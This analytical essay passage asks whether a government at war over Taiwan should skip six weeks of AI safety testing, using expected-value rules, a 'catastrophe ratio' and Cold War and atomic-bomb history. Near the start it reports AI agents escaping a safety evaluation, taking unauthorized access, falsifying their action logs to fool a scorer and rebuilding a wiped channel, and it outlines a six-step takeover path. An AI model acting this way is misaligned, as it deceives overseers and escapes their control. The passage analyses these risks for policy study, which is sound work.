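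In the Taiwan case, a government in a hurry would be tempted to leave out the same protections that OpenAI left out, because monitoring takes computing power and people's time. But the agents escaped during a safety evaluation, so testing has risks too. Another six weeks of it would mean provoking a dangerous model in a laboratory for that long, which is safer than fielding the model only if the laboratory can contain it.

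### From a local fault to a threat to both sides

For loss of control to become a catastrophe, much more would have to happen than happened in July. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, sketches a path that begins inside an AI company. Adapted to a war, it has six steps:

1. Training leaves a model with an aim that its developers did not intend.
2. The model pursues the aim outside the limits they set, and gains access that nobody gave it.
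3. It keeps a lasting foothold and hides it from the people who could remove it.
4. It secures computing power and draws newer, more capable models into the same effort.
5. It gains control of things that both sides need, such as communications, power or weapons.
6. Neither side can take that control back.

The July agents took the first two steps and began the third. In about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the log of their actions. These were small, obvious trials of a method for fooling the scorer. The investigators saw no case of agents erasing records of their earlier actions, but could not rule it out after July 13. In late August, Cotra expected that within about six months frontier agents would be able to maintain a hidden foothold in an AI company.

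The last three steps are conjecture. Cotra argues that newer models could strengthen the foothold, that the company would hand more work to AI, and that governments and armies would by then depend on the same systems. That is possible, but the companies would have to keep missing the signs as the operation grew, and the newer models would have to adopt the older ones' aims. The July agents picked up goals from one another, which is some evidence that this can happen, but they were copies of a few related models working on the same test. Cotra says that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the known cheating of six months earlier. The figure is an impression of how far events have moved toward a takeover, not the probability that one will happen.

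Physical limits could also break the chain. A frontier model needs large numbers of specialized chips, so it cannot run undetected on an office computer, and people can cut the power to a data center. Nuclear weapons are also hard to disarm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Fearon is right, a system that reached the fifth step would still face armed governments it could not easily defeat. Rendall and colleagues are more worried, partly because AI systems can copy themselves and might outnumber people as well as outthink them.

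War would make some of the steps easier. The July agents had to steal access and teach themselves to falsify records, but the Navy would give its model tools for breaking into Chinese networks and tell it to stay hidden there. An operator who saw the model copy itself onto another server might not be able to tell whether it was misaligned or carrying out its mission. The model would also begin with footholds on both sides, since it would work inside American networks and attack Chinese ones. If the Americans then lost control of it, their warning to Beijing would sound like a trick, and Chinese commanders would probably treat whatever the system did as an American attack.

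That last possibility matters because it doesn't require all six steps, so it requires less of the AI than any other route from a misaligned model to a shared loss. A system that completed only the first three steps could disable something its operators had told it to leave alone, such as the network China uses to control its nuclear forces. People on one side might then widen the war because they thought the other side had escalated.

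### Is this danger new?

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race for superintelligence. They regard two of them, falling behind a rival and setting off a war, as familiar from earlier arms races. The third, which they call new, is losing control of humanity's future to agents far more intelligent than people. But weapons have escaped their users' control before, which raises the question of exactly what is new about this danger.

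On September 25, 1915, the British army released about 140 tons of chlorine from cylinders at Loos, in northern France. The wind was weak and changeable. In some places the gas moved toward the German trenches and helped the infantry advance, and in others it hung in front of the British lines or drifted back into them. One officer refused to take responsibility for opening the cylinders, but his divisional commander ordered the release to go ahead. More than 2,000 British soldiers became gas casualties, although few of them died. The army had lost control of the gas, in the everyday sense, once it was released, but the harm stayed confined because chlorine thins as it spreads and the cylinders held a limited amount. The argument for accepting higher accident risk to win a war therefore applies to accidents like this one.

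Germs can multiply, which removes that limit. How far they spread depends on the disease. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of them downwind of the site. The outbreak ended there because anthrax rarely passes between people. Influenza is far more contagious, and a strain that went around the world in 1977 was so similar to viruses from about 1950 that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. As far as anyone knows, it was not a weapon, but a contagious weapon could spread in the same way, into neutral countries and back to the state that made it. Biological weapons therefore already carried the risk of harm that reaches everyone without further help from its makers.

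Software can also spread this way. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. Within hours it was wrecking computers at companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Russia shared in the losses, but Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days. NotPetya kept doing what it was programmed to do, and defenders who understood the program could block it.

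Nuclear war is the closest match in scale, and governments have lived with that risk for decades. Since the 1980s, climate scientists have warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world, so that hunger might kill more people in neutral countries than the bombs killed in the countries at war. Researchers disagree about how much smoke there would be, but on the more pessimistic estimates everyone would share the losses, which would be largely irreversible and have no clear upper limit. Even the side with more warheads left would have won nothing worth having.

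Unlike frontier AI, nuclear weapons can benefit a state without being used. A missile can deter an enemy from its silo, and a catastrophe normally requires somebody to launch it. Even the Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues mention as a precedent for automating that decision, was a backup for use after an attack. An AI model helps to win a war only while it is running, which is also when it can cause an accident. Biological weapons have the same drawback, which is one reason the United States gave them up in 1969. Commanders had little use for a weapon they could not direct, but they have a great deal of use for frontier AI.

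Earlier weapons could already turn on their owners, spread by themselves, harm neutrals or make victory worthless. An accident that works against the people trying to end it would be new. Chlorine gas can't wait for better conditions, and a virus can evolve resistance to a drug but can't find out what doctors plan to do next and prepare for it. A misaligned AI system might find out people's plans and prepare for them, and might behave well until stopping it had become difficult. The agents that rebuilt their message board soon after OpenAI's security team had unknowingly wiped it got around a repair on a small scale, but they were not trying to defeat their makers and did not outmatch them once the makers were paying attention. Rendall and colleagues' claim therefore survives in a narrower form, that more capable systems could cause accidents of this new kind. The testers in the Taiwan case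 want six weeks partly to find out whether the model would be capable enough.

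## How the calculation changes when the loss would fall on everyone

The rule for confined losses doesn't apply if a new model might be able to defeat attempts to stop it, because the rule assumes that the war would still have a winner after the accident. Rendall and colleagues object that a race for superintelligence might have no human winner, since people could lose control of the technology. In that case, they write, "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses."

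Rendall and colleagues write mainly about peacetime rivalry and about systems far more capable than today's, but their objection also applies to a war over Taiwan if fielding a model early would even slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. The objection does not by itself show that fielding the model would be wrong. States with nuclear weapons already accept some chance of catastrophe for security, and many people think they are right to. Whether a further risk is worth taking depends on how much it raises that chance, what taking it would achieve, and how much worse than defeat the catastrophe would be.

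### A rule for shared losses

Keep victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and put catastrophe at −C. The number C is the *catastrophe ratio*: how far catastrophe lies below defeat, measured in units of the gap between victory and defeat. If C is 3, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is three times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, and w the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The state's expected value is

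(1 − p)w − pC

The first part is the value of a possible victory, which the state gets only if no catastrophe happens. The second part is the loss from the catastrophe. Defeat adds nothing because its value is 0.

Suppose that skipping the last six weeks of tests raises w from 0.50 to 0.60 and p from 1 percent to 3 percent. Finishing the tests has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.01C, or 0.495 − 0.01C. Skipping them has an expected value of 0.97 × 0.60 − 0.03C, or 0.582 − 0.03C. Skipping them therefore adds 0.087 and subtracts a further 0.02C, so it is the better choice only if C is below 4.35.

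More generally, let g be what haste adds to the chance of winning and a what it adds to the chance of catastrophe. Let w₀ be the chance of winning if the government waits, and p₁ the chance of catastrophe if it does not. Haste pays when

g × (1 − p₁) > a × (C + w₀)

This is close to the rule for confined losses, g > a × H. The gain is slightly smaller because a catastrophe would cancel it, and C + w₀ replaces H. That sum is the full drop from what the state could have expected from the war to the catastrophe.

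| Case | Chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Haste pays if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50% → 60% | 1% → 3% | 4.35 |
| Half the gain | 50% → 55% | 1% → 3% | 1.9 |
| Twice the gain | 50% → 70% | 1% → 3% | 9.2 |
| Half the added risk | 50% → 60% | 1% → 2% | 9.3 |
| Much more added risk | 50% → 60% | 1% → 10% | 0.5 |
| A side that is losing | 10% → 20% | 1% → 3% | 4.75 |
| A world already in danger | 50% → 60% | 10% → 12% | 3.9 |

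The limit depends mostly on how the gain compares with the added risk, and little on the other numbers. A side that is losing badly has only slightly more reason to gamble than one with even odds, if the model would help both equally. A high starting risk makes the limit a little stricter, so existing danger is no reason to discount a little more.

There is also a limit to the added risk worth accepting, because a state with even odds can improve its chance of winning by at most 50 percentage points. If haste would raise the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 2 percent and C is above 48.5, even a model that guaranteed victory would not be worth the risk. There is no such limit when the loss is confined and H is small, which is why the ordinary wartime argument seemed so persuasive.

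### What it adds that the enemy would suffer too

A purely self-interested state would not count its enemy's ruin as an additional loss. The common objection to hasty use of AI, that an accident would threaten both sides, therefore gives such a state no more reason for caution than the threat to itself does. If one fault could destroy only the United States and another could destroy both the United States and China, an American government that cared only about Americans would value both outcomes at −C. One that hated China might even prefer the outcome in which both countries were destroyed.

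A shared catastrophe would cancel the benefit of winning, but in the example this only reduces the value of a ten-point gain in the chance of winning from 0.10 to 0.087. If catastrophe were no worse than defeat, C would be 0 and haste would clearly be the better choice. The objection that nobody would win such a war is therefore a strong reason to wait only if catastrophe is also several times worse than defeat.

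The enemy's losses also stop being useful if a catastrophe destroys both sides. Commanders often accept heavy casualties when they expect the other side to suffer more. An accident that sank two American ships and five Chinese ones might even improve America's chances of winning. After a catastrophe, however, no American government would be left to exploit China's losses, so they couldn't offset America's.

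The most practical difference is that enemies gain a common interest in preventing a loss of control. When American torpedoes failed in 1942, Japan benefited. But Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise warn that one state's loss of control would jeopardize the security of all. Hendrycks directs an AI safety research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In the Taiwan case, Beijing would therefore have something to gain if American testers found a dangerous fault before the Navy fielded the model.

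The United States acted on such an interest during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that states have the same incentive to share ways of aligning AI. Sharing them would be harder during a war, because an enemy that trusts its models more might field them sooner and fight better with them. Rival states' interests also overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a state that controls a highly capable AI also threatens its rivals' survival. Chinese leaders would therefore want the American model to stay under control but be of no use to the United States.

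If a country outside the war would gain nothing from either side's victory, any increase in the risk of an AI accident is a pure loss for it.

### Putting a size on C

The catastrophe ratio, C, is easier to picture on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and victory is 100. C then depends on how many of the 100 points a defeated country would keep. If it would keep 90, defeat takes 10 points and catastrophe would take the other 90, so C is 9. If it would keep 50, C is 1. In the example, C has to be below 4.35, so haste is rational only if the state would lose more than about 19 points in a defeat.

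The next table uses this scale. It assumes that a government that waits has an even chance of winning the war and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that not waiting raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points.

| Cost of defeat, as a share of the cost of catastrophe | C | Most added risk that the gain would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 2% | 49 | 0.2 points |
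| 10% | 9 | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 1 | 6.2 points |
| 100% | 0 | 16.5 points |

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They call the result "global Russian roulette" and would rather keep the risk near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test.

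The rule shows how bad those officials would have to think defeat is, compared with catastrophe, to justify haste. In the starkest case, waiting means certain defeat with no chance of catastrophe, and haste means certain victory unless a catastrophe happens. The largest risk worth taking then equals the share in the table's first column, so a 10 percent chance of catastrophe makes sense only if defeat would be at least a tenth as bad as catastrophe. In a more ordinary case, where haste adds ten percentage points to both the chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe, defeat would have to be about 72 percent as bad.

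### "Better dead than red"

Writers in the late 1950s and early 1960s argued about how bad defeat would be compared with extinction, though they didn't put a number on it. Worldview's May 1958 editorial *The Quick and the Dead* describes the dispute. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the clergyman John Collins were leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament. They held that the West should risk temporary Soviet dominance if that was necessary to avoid annihilation. The American editor Irving Kristol replied by asking whether no world could ever be preferable to some worlds. He argued that people killed by the bomb would be no more dead than soldiers killed in past battles.

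*Worldview* answered that having no world is never better than having one, and that a man may choose death for himself only so that others can live. Wrigley (1958), in a letter answering Kristol in *The Spectator*, pointed out that past soldiers had fought partly to secure liberty for their comrades and children, and that the victims of a nuclear war would have neither. This is a good reply to Kristol's claim about the dead, because it identifies something that extinction would destroy besides individual lives. But it doesn't show that every world is better than none. A world in which everyone suffered constant torture would be worse, though few people thought that Soviet rule came close to that.

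In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) was willing to suppose that communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed. He argued that later generations could still improve it, as people had reformed or swept away many earlier tyrannies, but that nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses." He made the same argument against any communists who would rather see mankind end than see the other side win.

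Russell had argued about this in 1958 with the American philosopher Sidney Hook. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalled citing two Mongol emperors a generation apart, Genghis Khan, whose times were horrible, and Kublai Khan, whose times were admirable. But Hook could have cited plenty of examples of things getting worse, so historical examples did not settle the matter. Russell preferred the course that left room for hope, and admitted that this was "not a logical argument."

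Suppose that defeat takes away half of what makes life good for 20 years, after which the country recovers fully. If the government counts only those 20 years, defeat is half as bad as extinction and C is 1. If it counts 100 years, the country loses the equivalent of 10 good years through defeat and 100 through extinction, so C is 9. Over 500 years, C is 49. The more of the future a government cares about, the larger C becomes, provided that people recover from defeat. The *Worldview* editorial relied on much the same idea in suggesting that after 500 years it would not seem very important which superpower had won.

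Hook (1962) returned to the argument in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in *Partisan Review*. He thought that defeat would cost people the freedom to choose their own way of life and to say no to tyranny, and he rejected the view that survival at any moral cost is better than nonexistence. If fear of a holocaust justified giving in, Hook wrote, those who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to die resisting evils that others were now ready to live under. That is a fair challenge to someone who thinks nothing is worth dying for, but it doesn't show that the people who fought Hitler would have risked everyone else's lives. They risked their own so that others could live in freedom.

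But much of Hook's case concerned the probability of catastrophe and would stand even if C were very large. He called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life, and he was convinced that no such war would come if the West was ready to fight one. He thought surrender might not prevent one, because a nuclear-armed communist China could turn on the Soviet Union, and the West would end up "both Red and Dead." If Hook was right, standing firm added nothing to the risk, so no value of C would count against it. Russell thought that with bombers on instant alert, an accidental war would become almost certain as the years passed, so the two could have agreed about C and still disagreed about what to do.

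The German philosopher Karl Jaspers came much closer to a direct comparison. According to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), he regarded totalitarian rule and nuclear annihilation as equal dangers. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), he held that people may stake all life "for the sake of the life that is worth living." His view makes C about 0 on the scale used here, though he would probably have disliked the scale because he distrusted strategists' detached calculations. But anyone who shares his view of defeat and does calculate will accept a great deal of risk, as the table's last row shows.

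The political scientist Hans Morgenthau admired the book but saw a difficulty with its praise of sacrifice. People give meaning to their deaths by dying for a cause that others will carry on, or at least remember, and a nuclear war could leave nobody to do either. Jaspers could reply that a life without freedom is still not worth preserving, but the evidence is against that as a general claim. Hundreds of millions of people lived under Stalin and Mao, and the great majority went on working, marrying and raising children. They suffered terribly, but they do not seem to have thought everyone would be better off dead.

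At the opposite extreme, Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, treated extinction as an infinite loss because it would end every purpose, not just a particular one as an ordinary defeat does. Schell concluded that once people learn that a war might cause extinction, they have "no right to gamble," and that morally the possibility is the same as the certainty. Taken literally, this would undermine the case for testing AI. If a 3 percent chance of extinction is morally the same as certainty, then so is a 1 percent chance, and six weeks of tests that cut the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent would achieve nothing. Making C very large but finite preserves most of Schell's warning while still counting a reduction in risk as a benefit.

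"Better dead than red" is a poor guide to decisions because it only ranks the two outcomes. Someone who would much rather be red than dead might have a C of 2 and still favor haste in the example. Someone who would prefer extinction to defeat has a negative C. A side with a C of −0.2 and a 10 percent chance of winning would prefer catastrophe to continuing the war, so it would welcome a dangerous model even if the model didn't help it win. Russell was sure that Hitler, once beaten, would have preferred human extinction to surrender. Another contributor to the 1962 symposium rejected both the slogan and its reverse because there were still many ways to avoid the choice. That objection applies even more to a government whose immediate alternative to haste is using an older model for six more weeks.

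### How bad defeats have been

The gap between victory and defeat includes only what differs between them. In a war over Taiwan, it excludes the sailors who would die and the factories that would burn whichever side won. The gap is therefore often smaller than the war's total harm suggests, and a smaller gap means a larger C.

The same defeat can also harm two allies very unequally. In 1975 the United States and South Vietnam both failed to keep South Vietnam independent. More than 58,000 Americans had died, but the United States remained free, rich and powerful, while South Vietnam disappeared as a state. The victors sent hundreds of thousands of its people to "reeducation" camps, and hundreds of thousands more fled by sea.

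Even conquest can be temporary. Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945 with millions dead, many of their cities in ruins and foreign armies in charge. West Germany was a democracy by 1949. Japan regained its independence in 1952, and by the end of the 1960s it had overtaken West Germany as the capitalist world's second-largest economy. Most Germans and Japanese were probably better off a generation later than they would have been if Hitler or Japan's wartime government had won. For them, defeat turned out to be only a little worse than victory would have been, or even better, although few could have known it in 1944.

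These recoveries depended on who won. The Western occupiers soon wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union. East Germans got another dictatorship, which lasted 40 years, though it too ended. Germany's conquests show how much worse an occupation can be. The Nazis killed roughly nine in ten of Poland's Jews, about three million people, and almost as many other Poles. They also planned to starve or deport tens of millions of people who lived farther east.

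Russell's argument about later generations has little force for a people facing genocide, because murdered people do not recover. If their government counts only its own members, defeat may be nearly as bad as catastrophe, which would put C close to 0. The wartime argument is strongest in this case, even for a very dangerous system. The catastrophe would still kill many people whom the genocide would have spared, but that objection rests on their interests rather than those of the genocide's victims.

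### A tyranny that could not end

Russell's argument would also fail if a tyranny could last forever. Jaspers saw this possibility just after the Second World War, in a passage quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*. Foreign armies had freed Germany from the Nazis, but if dictatorship took over the English-speaking countries as well, he wrote, there would "no longer be an outside, nor a liberation." He added that nobody can enslave people forever, but thought this a very distant comfort.

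Hook wrote that a communist government that alone had nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 gives Russell some support, because a feared tyranny ended without a world war. That support is limited because the Soviet government never had a nuclear monopoly or ruled the whole world, and its citizens could compare their lives with those of people outside.

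AI could remove some of the weaknesses that have brought tyrannies down. Dictators grow old, and their heirs quarrel. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot at crowds, and officials hide dissent or join it. Machines could watch everybody, take over the work of the police and army, and follow a dictator's instructions after his death. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance might make an "unshakable totalitarian regime" possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expressed a similar fear in 2024 when he argued that the United States must stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues oppose the race he recommended but call the fear reasonable.

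The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define an existential catastrophe as extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. They count a permanent worldwide tyranny as one, even if nobody dies. Under the definitions used here, such a tyranny is a terrible defeat rather than a catastrophe, because the winning side's rulers would still enjoy their victory. But if it destroys more than half of what extinction would destroy, as their definition implies, C is below 1.

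Even a modest chance that the loss would be permanent changes the earlier result. C was 49 when defeat took away half of life's value for 20 years out of 500. If there is a 10 percent chance that the loss never ends, C falls to about 14. At 50 percent, it falls below 3, and haste becomes the better choice in the example. Russell and his opponents disagree mostly about this probability, and past tyrannies are poor evidence for estimating it if AI removes the things that ended them.

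This is the best argument for taking a large risk to win, but it needs a strong link between the particular war and permanent tyranny. Losing Taiwan would not by itself let China rule the United States, let alone the world. China would also have to build far more powerful AI, use it to dominate other nuclear powers and then maintain that dominance. Suppose that losing Taiwan would otherwise be 2 percent as bad for Americans as catastrophe, and that permanent tyranny would be half as bad as catastrophe. A 5 percent chance that the defeat leads to permanent tyranny lowers C from 49 to about 22, still far above the example's limit of 4.35. The chance would have to be about one in three to bring C below the limit.

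The calculation also depends on how much *more* likely permanent tyranny is after defeat than after victory. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. A war would probably increase that danger, since governments at war tend to take more power and become more secretive.

The fear of a permanent AI-backed dictatorship is also in tension with the fear of losing control of AI. A dictator can't use AI to rule forever unless the AI stays obedient, perhaps for centuries. If very capable systems are hard to control, a regime that depended on them might be among the first to lose control, but if they are easy to control, American haste is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Both dangers can still be real if a careful developer could control such systems and a hurried one could not. In that case, a government that wants to prevent a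 permanent tyranny has a reason to test its own models properly.

### Taipei, Washington and Beijing

People in Taiwan would have the most to lose from a Chinese victory. They would probably lose their elections and free press, as people in Hong Kong largely did after Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and many of their leaders would go to prison or into exile. They could hope for eventual reform, though it might not come until their children were old. Taiwan spent 38 years under martial law before its own rulers lifted it in 1987, and it became a democracy in the following decade.

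If the United States lost a war over Taiwan, it would have failed in a long commitment, and Japan and the Philippines would doubt its promises to them. It might also lose access to the factories that make a large share of the world's advanced chips, though fighting could wreck those factories whoever won. Americans would keep their government and their way of life. The harm would be much greater if defeat led to further wars, as supporters of defending Taiwan often fear.

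Defeat for Beijing would mean failing to take Taiwan, which the People's Republic has never governed. Most Chinese citizens could go on living much as before. But the Communist Party has staked a good deal of its standing on unification, and its leaders might fear that losing the war would end their rule. If they treat that as the end of China, they will act as though C were very small.

Suppose people in Taiwan consider defeat 30 percent as bad as catastrophe, and Americans consider it 2 percent as bad. C is then about 2.3 for Taipei and 49 for Washington. Even if the two governments agreed on every probability in the example, Taipei would want the model in service at once, while Washington should wait for the tests. But the model belongs to the Americans, who have less to lose from defeat. They could decide to give Taiwan's losses as much weight as their own, but they would then be running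 the risk for an ally's sake, and nothing in Hegseth's comparison of risks suggests he had this in mind. If Washington counts only American interests, a ten-point gain in the chance of winning would justify about a fifth of a percentage point of added risk, a difference that six weeks of testing could hardly detect.

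## Choosing when nobody knows the probability

The rule for shared losses requires a probability of catastrophe, which no government at war could measure for a new AI model. American physicists faced a similar problem during the Second World War, when they wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. At very high temperatures, the nuclei of light atoms can fuse and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused, they might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. The reaction could then spread around the world. The physicists had the same worry about the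 hydrogen in seawater. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that a single secret test could have caused the disaster, whether it was German or American.

Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Another member of the group, Hans Bethe, calculated how readily two nitrogen nuclei would react and found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely." Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that this soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he returned. Later, at the Los Alamos laboratory, Teller had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

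Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb exploded. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the most dangerous case, and the losses were still larger at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was lowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where it was about 1.6.

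No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. Even with a much larger bomb, an effect that Compton had discovered in the 1920s would have removed more energy. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Many of the scientists had joined the project so that Hitler would not be the only leader with an atomic bomb, which Ord considers a reasonable aim given what they knew. That aim no longer applied by the day of the test, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. The United States was still fighting Japan, but it was winning, so the bomb could shorten the war but was unlikely to change who won. Even a very small chance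 of igniting the atmosphere would have been much harder to justify than in 1942. The physicists who had studied the question thought there was no such chance. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the air would catch fire, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension.

### Compton's limit and Bethe's denial

Compton later wrote that it would have been "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." The remark appears in his 1956 memoir, 14 years after the conversation with Oppenheimer. It became famous in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of Compton's words in the interview match the memoir almost exactly, which leaves some doubt about how much of the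 interview took place.

The numerical limit comes from Buck's article. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster were more than "approximately three in one million," and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times as strict. This is probably a slip, since Buck and a 1975 article by the radiation physicist Horace Dudley that revived the story both give three in a million.

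It is more doubtful that Compton ever set such a limit. In the memoir he required a firm and reliable conclusion that a bomb could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no number. The 1946 report contains no probability either. It compares energies, and a safety factor of 1.6 does not translate into odds, so it is hard to see which calculation could have produced a figure slightly below three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the same limit for losing control of AI, can defend it on its merits, but the historical precedent is weak.

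Compton's remark, like "better dead than red," only ranks two outcomes, whereas the limit would show how much worse he thought one was than the other. Suppose the bomb improved the Allies' chance of winning by ten percentage points. Someone who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return would have a catastrophe ratio of about 33,000, far above any value the comparison of past defeats suggested.

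Bethe denied for decades that there had been any real doubt. He wrote in reply to Dudley in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 1982 he said that he hadn't believed in it "from the first minute." He told Horgan that during the Trinity test he worried only that a part he had helped to design would fail. He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations.

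Bethe is a reliable source on what he himself thought, and probably on what his colleagues thought in 1945. But by Bethe's own account, Oppenheimer called ignition "a terrible possibility" and went straight to Compton, so at least one leading physicist was worried for a time in 1942. "Simply impossible" is also stronger than what Bethe's colleagues concluded in 1946.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

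Hundreds of later nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, some more than a thousand times as powerful as Trinity, confirmed Bethe's conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the air. They don't show whether the physicists had enough evidence in 1945 to be sure of this to within a few chances in a million.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such confidence is hard to justify. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated the probability given that the argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

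P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the figure the expert reports, and the last term is the risk from the possibility that the expert has made a mistake. Suppose the reported figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The true probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

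The formula applies even when the expert reports that a disaster is impossible. If the ignition calculation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, and a serious error meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition, the total risk was 1 in a million, below the limit Buck reported. If both chances were 1 in 100, the risk was 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times the limit. No physicist in 1945 could easily have shown which pair of figures was more accurate.

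Serious mistakes in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe a safety report for an American particle accelerator, in which physicists put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3 percent chance of being unsound, far more than the risk it was meant to measure. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two other scientists found a gap in the argument. The physicists had reasoned from the survival of the Earth and the stars, but even in a universe where such disasters did happen, anyone able to make that argument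 would live on a planet that had survived.

In 1954, nuclear physicists expected Castle Bravo, an early hydrogen bomb test, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a crew member on a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. Ord notes that they had spent longer on this calculation than their predecessors had spent on atmospheric ignition, and knew more about the reactions. He therefore doubts that anyone in 1945 could have put the chance of a major error below 1 percent.

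The comparison is slightly unfair to the ignition team, who deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were uncertain. But a worst-case estimate can protect against misjudging a known quantity, not against leaving out a process, as the Bravo designers did.

Better review might have helped. Wartime secrecy kept outside scientists from checking the ignition calculation, and the people who did check it wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that a second group could have worked on the problem independently, with a "red team" making the best case against proceeding. A government at war in 2026 would keep its assessment of a new model secret too, and its reviewers would be hoping for a particular answer.

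The possibility of a mistake is a reason to raise an estimate only when the estimate is tiny, because almost any other figure would be higher. An estimate of 2 percent could as easily be too high as too low, so none of this is a general argument for caution. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove it is safe. They reply that, with no plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel out.

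### Why AI has no equivalent calculation

The ignition question was hard, but the physicists knew what they had to calculate. They had theories of fusion and radiation, and the air would not burn if it lost energy faster than fusion released it. No one has a theory of which aims a frontier model's training produced. To make a comparable calculation for the model, someone would need such a theory and would then have to predict what the model would do in the field and whether people could stop it.

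An analyst could roughly estimate the probability of a catastrophe by guessing the probability of each of the six steps that lead to it from a local fault, given the steps before it, and multiplying. If each step has a 30 percent chance, the result is 0.07 percent. At 50 percent it is 1.6 percent, and at 70 percent it is 12 percent. All three guesses are defensible for at least some of the steps, but the highest result is about 160 times the lowest.

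In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The results appeared in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean about 16 percent. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems," and their median answer was 10 percent.

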